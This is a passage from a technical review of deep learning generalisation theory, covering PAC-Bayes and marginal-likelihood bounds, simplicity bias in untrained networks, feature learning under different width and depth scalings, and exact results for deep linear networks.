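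Cao and Gu later proved a similar bound for deeper networks. In their survey *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) describe the bound's main term as non-vacuous but not very tight, with values close to 1 once more than 20% of the labels are corrupted.

### The probability of the labels before training

The output kernel K, which describes networks before training, leads to a different complexity term. The marginal likelihood p(y) is the probability that the distribution of untrained networks gives to the training labels. (Minus its logarithm is the free energy of singular learning theory.) At infinite width the starting outputs are Gaussian with covariance K, so for labels without noise

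ln p(y) = −½yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ ln det(2πK)

The fit term, −½yᵀK⁻¹y, is close to zero if the labels vary in the ways that K favours. It has the same form as the complexity term of Arora and colleagues. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes the "striking resemblance" between their bound and a marginal likelihood that uses the NTK as its kernel. The volume term, −½ ln det(2πK), penalises spreading probability over many possible label lists.

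For example, if K is 1 for each of two training inputs and 0.9 between them, the volume term is −1.01. For the labels (1, 1), the fit term is −0.53 and the total is −1.53, while for (1, −1), the fit term is −10 and the total is −11.0. If K is 0 between the inputs, the total is −2.84 for both pairs of labels. The correlated kernel therefore gives more probability than the uncorrelated one to labels that agree, and much less to labels that disagree.

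Bayesian model comparison chooses between models by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* describes Occam's razor as built into this ratio, because a model that can produce many data sets must give each a low probability.

### From marginal likelihood to a guarantee

In binary classification, only the sign of the output matters, so p(y) is the probability that a random network has the right sign at every training input. Valle-Pérez and Louis turned this probability into a PAC-Bayes bound. The bound uses the distribution of untrained networks as the prior and applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the training labels.

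The core of the argument is short. A function with test error of at least ε gets N independent training labels right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. On average over training sets, the functions that are this bad and still fit the labels therefore hold at most (1 − ε)ᴺ of the prior probability. By Markov's inequality, they hold at most (1 − ε)ᴺ/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. All the functions that fit hold p(y), so the bad ones make up at most a fraction

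(1 − ε)ᴺ/(δ p(y))

of them. Setting this fraction to a small number γ and solving for ε almost gives the theorem. One complication remains, because the resulting ε depends on p(y) and hence on the training set, so the argument has to cover many values of ε at once. The full proof pays for this with an extra ln N and a denominator of N − 1:

−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/p(y)) + ln N + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ))/(N − 1)

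This bound holds with probability 1 − δ over the training set and 1 − γ over the draw of the network. With 10,000 examples, δ = γ = 0.05 and p(y) = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it is 9.7%. Although e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is a very small probability, it amounts to only 0.1 nats per label.

With random labels the bound cannot fall much below 50%, the error rate of guessing. There are 2ᴺ ways to label N examples, and their probabilities add up to 1, so a random labelling typically has a p(y) of about 2⁻ᴺ or less. The logarithm on the left always keeps the bound below 100%, so for two classes a bound is useful only if it is below 50%.

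The bound can be much tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds that centre a Gaussian on one set of trained weights, because many sets of weights give the same function. For instance, reordering 512 hidden neurons gives 512! arrangements with the same output. If the prior treats all neurons alike, a distribution that covers every ordering diverges from the prior by about 2,690 nats less than one that covers a single ordering. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the divergence between distributions over functions never exceeds the divergence between the corresponding distributions over parameters.

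They also show that the bound can shrink at the right rate. The marginal likelihood is a product of the probabilities of each label given the earlier ones. If networks trained on m examples have an error of about cm^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the next label costs about cm^(−α) nats. Adding up these costs and dividing by N gives

cN^(−α)/(1 − α)

For α = ½, this is twice the actual error at every large N. The constant is larger if the networks tend to fail on the same inputs.

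### Tests on real networks

Valle-Pérez and Louis ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures, including ResNets and DenseNets, on five image data sets. They merged the classes into two and usually trained with Adam until the training error was zero. They computed the marginal likelihood from the infinite-width kernel. When no formula for the kernel was available, they estimated it from random networks.

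With 10,000 training images, the bound rose with the share of corrupted labels and correctly ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. As the training set size N grew, the bound and the test error fell as roughly the same power of N, with an exponent that depended mostly on the data set. On 1,000 images of Japanese characters, the bound correctly predicted that the error would be lowest with average pooling (averaging neighbouring signals), higher with max pooling (keeping only the largest) and highest with no pooling. It also tracked the effect of network depth on MNIST.

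These figures are predictions more than guarantees. The theorem assumes that training picks a network as Bayesian inference would, but the experiments used ordinary optimisers. To connect the two, Valle-Pérez and Louis rely on earlier evidence that stochastic gradient descent finds each function with roughly its Bayesian probability. They also approximated p(y) in a way that probably distorted the exponents. The bound does not account for the choice of optimiser, and it cannot reflect the effect of width because it uses the kernel of an infinitely wide network.

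In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), a network trained with added, wrongly labelled "attack" examples still fits the original training set but predicts worse on new inputs. The marginal likelihood of the original set stays the same, so the marginal-likelihood bound does not reflect the worse predictions. However, *Position* (2025), which argues that many generalisation measures are fragile, contrasts the bound with measures computed after training, many of which vary widely with the optimiser, the batch size and early stopping.

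### A built-in Occam's razor

The bound is low only if untrained networks are already likely to compute functions like the target. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this on functions that map seven bits to one. Each function can be written as a list of 128 outputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew 100 million random parameter settings for a tanh network with ten layers of 40 neurons, and measured the complexity b of each resulting function by how far its list of outputs could be compressed.

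When the starting weights had scale σ_w = 1, a function's probability fell roughly as 2⁻ᵇ. The number of functions with complexity b grows as about 2ᵇ, so the two trends cancelled and random networks were almost equally likely to have any level of complexity. With σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the larger number of complex functions. If probability fell only slightly more slowly than 2⁻ᵇ, as 2^(−0.9b), functions with b = 100 would together be 256 times as likely as those with b = 20.

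Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest, with 1,000 random initialisations for each target. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given set of 64 training labels, and a learner that picks one uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 1 had much lower test error than those with σ_w = 8, but both did badly on very complex targets.

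In another test, with 100 training inputs, they discarded every function above a complexity limit. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, raising it steadily increased the uniform learner's error but hardly affected the network with σ_w = 1, because that network rarely learned complicated functions even when they were available.

They also predicted the complexity of the trained networks by multiplying the probability of each level of complexity before training by (1 − ε)ᵐ, the chance that a function with error ε fits m labels. For ε, they used the error of the most accurate functions at that level. The predictions captured the main trends for both weight scales and several training set sizes. A calculation at infinite width also closely matched the trained networks, although their depth-to-width ratio was 0.25.

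They also trained fully connected networks with layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with the weight scale σ_w and with depth. On MNIST, the advantage of the smaller weight scale shrank when they corrupted 25% or 50% of the labels. These networks were too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so the image results support the explanation only by analogy.

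The experiments are good evidence that the distribution of untrained networks matters, but they don't settle whether simplicity is the relevant property. For tanh networks, σ_w = 1 is close to the effective theory's critical setting, and σ_w = 8 is far into the chaotic regime, where different inputs lose most of their correlation in the kernel. A kernel with little correlation between inputs generalises poorly on any smooth target, so one can describe the same change without mentioning compression. Mingard and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary, because kernel theory shows how a kernel must match the data and they hope that simplicity explains why it often does.

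### Objections to marginal likelihood

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that marginal likelihood is the wrong measure of how well a trained model will predict, because it measures how probable the training data were before training. It is the product of the probabilities the model gives each label after seeing the earlier examples. Predictions made after two examples therefore count as much as those made after thousands, although only the later ones resemble how the finished model is used.

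They illustrate this with 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. A model with all nine frequencies recovered the curve much better than one with only three. But the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the small model and 28.9 for the large one, or odds of about 65 billion to one in favour of the small model. The large model predicted better from about 50 points onwards, but its marginal likelihood did not overtake the small model's until 297 points. With a prior under which higher frequencies tend to be weaker, the same large model did well at every sample size.

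Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They estimated marginal likelihood with the Laplace approximation, which approximates the posterior distribution around the trained weights as a Gaussian. With a narrow prior on the weights, the estimates correlated positively with test accuracy. With wider priors the correlation turned negative, although the width of the prior hardly affected test accuracy.

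Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the later predictions in the product. It correlated positively with accuracy for both narrow and wide priors, though the largest convolutional networks were outliers because they were overconfident.

The PAC-Bayes connection does not remove these problems. As Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, some PAC-Bayes bounds improve whenever marginal likelihood rises, but only for a prior chosen before seeing the data. Comparing k priors requires an extra ln k in the bound, and tuning a prior continuously amounts to comparing infinitely many. In the extreme case, a prior concentrated on one memorised solution gives the training labels a probability near 1 but guarantees nothing about performance on new data. Wilson, one of Lotfi's co-authors on this critique, argues elsewhere that PAC-Bayes bounds help explain deep learning.

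*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) replies that high marginal likelihood does guarantee good performance on new data if the Bayesian inference is done correctly, and regards the debate as "far from concluded". *On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood* (2023) offers a different kind of support by showing that training a model to fill in hidden parts of its input, as developers did with the language model BERT, raises the model's log marginal likelihood. This links the quantity to a very successful method, but doesn't show that marginal likelihood ranks finished models correctly.

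Some of the objections also have less force against the bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis. They fix the prior through the architecture and the starting weights, and unlike the Laplace approximation, the infinite-width calculation does not penalise the number of parameters. In two-class problems, multiplying K by 100 does not change the sign of any output, so p(y) stays the same, whereas in regression a wider prior can make p(y) arbitrarily small. The objection about early predictions still applies. A high marginal likelihood under a fixed prior is therefore good evidence that a model generalises, but a low one is weak evidence that it does not.

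### Accurate averages or guaranteed limits

These disputes reflect a disagreement about what a theory of generalisation should provide. In their overview of deep learning theory, Simon and colleagues favour "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". They want a theory like those of physics, with well-tested approximations and predictions that experiments can refute. They expect it to fail for some small or specially constructed networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of the networks people use.

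An advantage of bounds is that they need little information about the data. Valle-Pérez and Louis list rigour as one of seven goals for a theory of generalisation, alongside others such as correct trends and efficient computation. They consider the average-case formula for kernel regression one of the most accurate predictions based on established theory. But using the formula requires knowing the data distribution, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound needs only the training set and a prior, and holds for any distribution as long as the examples are drawn from it independently.

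An average-case estimate can also be computed without knowing the data distribution, as in generalised cross-validation. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) calls classical capacity bounds "vacuous at practical scale" and estimates how fast training lowers the test loss by treating each training example in turn as a test example. This requires only that the examples be interchangeable. Such an estimate is right on average but can be wrong for a particular training set, whereas a bound limits the probability of being wrong.

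The value of that certainty depends on the purpose. A labelled test set is usually better than any of these theorems for certifying a finished network. A loose bound may also get the trend wrong, which matters when choosing an architecture or deciding how much data to collect. A bound is most useful when no labelled data can be spared for testing, or when a proof has to cover unseen data. Even then, the bound holds only if the new data come from the same source as the training set, which the average-case formulas also assume.

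## What changes when the network learns its own features?

A network learns features when training changes how its hidden layers represent the inputs. Its kernel then adapts to the labels, and the network can learn some tasks from far fewer examples than a fixed kernel needs. In the effective theory, the depth-to-width ratio r = L/n controls how much the kernel changes, but only under one way of scaling the weights and learning rates. Under another scaling, even infinitely wide networks learn features, so r is not a universal measure of complexity. The ratio also leaves out the number of training examples, which multiplies the effect of r in the one kind of deep network that theorists have solved exactly.

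### A task that a fixed kernel learns slowly

Suppose each input x consists of d = 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is y = (a·x)(b·x), where a and b are unknown perpendicular directions of length 1. A rotation-invariant kernel cannot favour this product over similar patterns in other directions, and there are d(d + 1)/2 − 1 = 500,499 linearly independent patterns of this kind. By the conservation law for learnability, their average learnability with 50,000 examples is at most about 0.1, so the test error is at least 0.81, compared with 1 for predicting zero on every input.

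Now take a network f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ(wⱼ·x)² with fixed output weights vⱼ = ±1 and very small random starting weights wⱼ. While its outputs are still close to zero, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes wⱼ to

wⱼ + 4ηvⱼMwⱼ, where M = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

On average, M has eigenvalue 1 along a + b, −1 along a − b and 0 in all other directions. Random variation adds eigenvalues of up to about 2√(d/N), or 0.28 for 50,000 examples. Repeated steps therefore turn the weights towards a + b if vⱼ is 1, and towards a − b if vⱼ is −1. These are the right features because the label equals ¼[((a + b)·x)² − ((a − b)·x)²].

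The directions the network finds are slightly wrong, with about 3d/N = 6% of their squared length pointing elsewhere. If the network combined them in the right proportions and learned nothing more, its test error would be about 0.12. To keep this accuracy as d grows, the network needs a number of examples proportional to d, whereas the kernel needs one proportional to d². Simon and colleagues list other tasks with Gaussian inputs in which the label depends on a few hidden directions and networks provably need fewer examples than kernel methods.

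The calculation depends on the small starting weights. If a network can fit the labels by moving each weight only slightly, its features stay random and its kernel stays almost fixed.

### How far the kernel moves

Theorists call training "lazy" if the features hardly change and "rich" if they change substantially. Simon and colleagues show both by training a network of 200 hidden ReLU neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden weights grew and clustered around the three target directions. When they multiplied the output by 30, the hidden weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Depth and width were the same in both runs, so their ratio r cannot explain the difference.

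The size of the output also explains what happens as networks get wider. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = n^(−(1+s)/2) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

where s is between 0 and 1 and the starting weights are random numbers of order 1. The untrained output is of order n^(−s/2). To change it by an amount of order 1, the n hidden signals must each move by about n^(−(1−s)/2). The kernel is an average over neurons, and the first-order effects of these movements largely cancel because the vⱼ have random signs. The kernel therefore changes by about the square of the movement, or 1/n^(1−s). The table gives these orders of magnitude for a width of 10,000.

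| Scaling | Starting output | Movement of each hidden signal | Change in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 (neural-tangent) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| s = ½ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| s = 1 (maximal-update) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

In deep networks every layer contributes to the change in the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Yaida found to be of order L/n^(1−s). With s = 0, the book's choice, this is r = L/n. The change comes from the NTK's differentials. The first, the dNTK, contains an odd number of output weights, so it averages to zero over random starting weights. But its correlation with the network's output is of order L/n, and the two second-order differentials contribute at the same order. A network with 10 layers and a width of 1,000 therefore changes its kernel by roughly 1%, up to coefficients that depend on the data and the activation function.

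Setting s = 1 gives the maximal-update scaling that Yang and Hu proposed in 2021. The change then does not shrink with width, so even infinitely wide networks learn features.

### What r still measures

Yaida's family of scalings connects the two cases and shows that r combines two effects that need not change together. If we widen a 10-layer network from 1,000 to 100,000 neurons per layer, we can keep the amount of feature learning the same by deepening the network just enough to hold L/n^(1−s) constant.

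| Scaling | New depth | L/n^(1−s), before and after | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| s = ½ | 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| s = 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The ratio r still governs how much the NTK varies between untrained networks. Under the book's scaling, it also governs feature learning, so the two increase together. For larger s, r no longer determines how much the network learns features. With s = ½ and depth proportional to √n, the network keeps learning features as it grows, even though r goes to zero. Yaida says earlier work missed this limit, and expects an expansion like the book's to work in it if L/√n is small.

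Networks with r close to zero thus learn no representations under neural-tangent scaling, but this is not true in general. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* makes the related claim that wider networks are simpler, at least when they are untrained or weakly trained.

Instead of either scaling, most practitioners use the standard parameterisation, which gives all weights the same learning rate. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), this also leads to a fixed kernel at infinite width if the training steps are small enough. Real networks trained this way do learn features, plausibly because their width is finite and their steps are larger than the infinite-width analysis allows.

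Networks under maximal-update scaling still have a macroscopic description, but it does not come from the expansion in 1/n. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) describes the trained network by kernels that compare the hidden signals for two inputs at two moments in training. At infinite width, the random starting weights do not affect how these kernels evolve. For 1,000 inputs, 100 moments and 10 layers, the kernels have about 5 × 10¹⁰ values, compared with about a million for the fixed-kernel description. These values depend on the labels as soon as training begins, whereas the book's couplings are the same for true and random labels.

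### Do networks of different widths learn the same function?

If the infinite-width limit with feature learning describes real networks, sufficiently wide networks should all behave alike. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by training networks of many widths under maximal-update scaling. They compared the loss, predictions on individual test examples and internal representations, using the widest network as a stand-in for the infinite limit.

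| Task | Training | Width at which networks nearly agree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m images | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet images | Four passes, with altered copies | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 text | One pass | about 4,000 |

These widths are realistic, since even the largest is only about a third of GPT-3's. In the CIFAR-5m networks, training changed the distribution of signals in the last block from a bell curve to a different shape that was almost the same at every large width. The networks had therefore learned similar features. This agreement across widths did not appear under neural-tangent scaling.

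On ImageNet and text, the agreement broke down as training went on, starting with the narrowest networks. Part of the difference came from random variation in the starting weights, which averaging several networks removes. But averages of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, and on harder tasks this remaining gap was much larger than the random part. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Geiger and colleagues had found that averages of narrow networks beat the best wide one. However, they trained their networks on the same images many times, and Vyas and colleagues also found that wider networks do not always do better when training repeats the same data.

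The limit works best when there is little data relative to the network's size. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) calls it "overly optimistic" about performance when there is a lot of data relative to the model's size. A theory for that case has to let data and width grow together.

### Effective depth

Exact results of this kind exist for deep linear networks. These networks compute only linear functions, but training them is a nonlinear problem because their output depends on products of weights. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved the Bayesian version of this problem, which in its simplest form means drawing networks at random and keeping only those that fit every training label. They took the number of examples N, the width n and the number of inputs d to infinity at fixed ratios, with N less than d.

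The average prediction turns out to be the same as in minimum-norm linear regression, whatever the width and depth. Only the variance between networks changes. It is the infinite-width variance times a factor V, which for starting weights of variance 1/n satisfies

V = uᴸ, where 1 − u = (N/n)(1 − ν/V)

and ν = yᵀK⁻¹y/N

Here L is the number of hidden layers and K is the kernel of the raw inputs, with entries xᵢ·xⱼ/d. ν compares the labels with the outputs of untrained networks. Its average is 1 for labels drawn from the kernel's Gaussian distribution, and it is larger if the labels are larger or follow patterns that have little weight in K. The NTK-based generalisation bound uses the same combination of kernel and labels.

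Physicists call such a rescaling "kernel renormalisation", because it has the same effect on the variance as multiplying the kernel by V. At infinite width, V is 1. As N/n grows, V moves towards ν, so the network learns one number from its labels, their overall strength.

Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, derived exact formulas for any depth, width and number of examples. They found a simple rule for networks whose depth and number of examples are both large but much smaller than the width. The predictions then depend on the architecture only through

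λ = LN/n

which they call the effective depth. The factor V is ν/(1 + t), where t solves ν = (1 + t)e^(λt). The table applies this rule to a network with 100 hidden layers and a width of 100,000, for data with ν = 4.

| Training examples | r | Effective depth λ | Variance factor V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 2.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 3.55 |

Even with r = 0.001, the infinite-width description is inaccurate. It gives V = 1 in both rows, which is wrong by a factor of more than two in the first and more than three in the second. The effective depth is r times N, so the description is accurate in this model only when r is small compared with 1/N. This confirms, for linear networks, the earlier worry that the book's expansion doesn't account for powers of N.

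Hanin and Zlokapa also connect the effective depth λ to complexity. They argue informally that a product of L random weight matrices acts mainly on about n/L directions, so n/L roughly counts the untrained network's degrees of freedom (1,000 for the network in the table). The effective depth is then the number of training examples per degree of freedom.

Greater effective depth changes the variance in directions that the training inputs do not cover, but not the average prediction, so it does not always improve predictions. When ν = 4, the rise in V from 1 to 3.55 increases the error of a single randomly chosen network. Li and Sompolinsky show that this error falls as the network widens if ν is above 1, and rises if ν is below 1. The error does not peak at an intermediate width, so widening these networks does not produce double descent. It does peak at N = d, but the position of that peak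 does not depend on the width.

Hanin and Zlokapa nevertheless prove that the marginal likelihood always rises with effective depth. For large networks whose width is proportional to N, it is highest when the depth is proportional to the width. In the example with ν = 4, the marginal likelihood and the error of a single network rise together, which supports the objection that marginal likelihood is an unreliable guide to test error. The result also favours networks that are too deep to train according to the book's theory. The two claims are compatible because Bayesian inference discards every random network that fails to fit the data, whereas gradient descent must start from a typical random network.

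These networks learn very little about their inputs, because rescaling a kernel by one number cannot pick out the directions a and b in the opening example. Li and Sompolinsky extended their method to ReLU networks with an approximation they describe as heuristic. The approximation's predictions agreed well with simulations when the networks were only moderately deep and not too narrow.

### Nonlinear networks near interpolation

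*Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) studies networks with several nonlinear layers that learn rich features. Their width is proportional to the number of inputs, and they have enough data to be near the interpolation threshold. A random network generates the labels, and the learner is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it makes the best possible use of the data and of what it knows about how the labels were generated. Its performance is therefore a limit on what any training method can achieve on such a task.

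The calculation predicts sudden transitions as the amount of data grows. With enough data, the best solution is for the learner's neurons to specialise, each matching part of the target network. Specialisation begins in the layers near the input and spreads to deeper ones, and within a layer some neurons specialise before others. Training algorithms can miss this solution and settle on worse ones, which the theory also predicts. A single complexity measure that changes smoothly with N, such as λ, would not reveal these transitions. But labels from a random network lack the structure of photographs or text, so the predicted thresholds may not apply to real data.

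### Following the kernel through training

Litman and Guo take a different approach, which allows any smooth architecture and any data. Instead of predicting how the kernel will change, they record it during the training run. At each moment, the training errors change the outputs on the training set through one kernel matrix and the outputs on the test set through another. For squared loss and very small steps, adding up these changes gives

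total change in test outputs = A × (total change in training outputs)

where the matrix A depends on both kernels throughout the run. The equation is exact even if the kernels change greatly. If the kernel stays fixed, A is the matrix of ordinary kernel regression. The proof relies on the fact that both changes pass through the parameters. A pattern of training errors that never moves the parameters cannot affect any prediction, on training or test inputs. For losses other than squared loss, a remainder term can appear.

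One test of the equation used a network whose kernel had changed by 4.8 times its initial size at one point in training and by 2.4 times at the end. The predicted changes in test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of 0.165. An exact equation should leave no error, so this error presumably comes from finite training steps and numerical approximations.

The theorem's exactness is less informative than it sounds, because some matrix always turns one given list of changes into another. The theorem's contribution is to show how to build A from the kernels. We can compute A only after training, since the kernels depend on the whole run, including the noise in the labels. The theorem can therefore help explain why a particular network generalised, but it can't predict whether a network will generalise before it is trained.

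Litman and Guo also use it to explain why fitting noise can be harmless. They define the reservoir as the patterns of error that training leaves unchanged, and prove that noise there has no effect on test predictions. In an overparameterised network, however, the kernel matrix between training inputs is usually invertible. Training then reduces every pattern of error at least slightly, and the reservoir is empty. The explanation must therefore rely on patterns that training reduces only a little, where the theory limits the effect of noise but does not guarantee that it is zero. The theorem also does not predict how much of the noise will fall into these patterns.

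The estimate that Litman and Guo obtain by treating training examples as test examples does lead to a prediction one can test. It gives a rule for when changing a parameter should lower the test loss. For a batch of b examples, the rule is to update the parameter only if

(mean gradient)² > (variance of the gradient across examples)/(b − 1)

With 101 examples, the mean must exceed a tenth of the standard deviation. The derivation assumes that the examples are independent and that each batch is new to the network. The second assumption fails once training reuses data.

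A version of this rule built into AdamW, a standard optimiser, was tested on three tasks prone to overfitting. On division modulo 97, with a quarter of all cases as training data, a small transformer reached 95% accuracy on the remaining cases after 5,950 steps instead of 29,450. A network solving a differential equation from noisy starting data reached a set accuracy in 2.4 times fewer steps than with the best-tuned AdamW. When a language model with half a billion parameters was fine-tuned on data about which of two answers is better, with 30% of the pairs reversed, its accuracy rose from 0.566 to 0.641.

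These gains are useful and support the idea that gradients on which examples disagree mostly carry noise. They are weaker evidence for the changing-kernel account, because the rule uses only the gradients from a single step and would be the same if the kernel were fixed.
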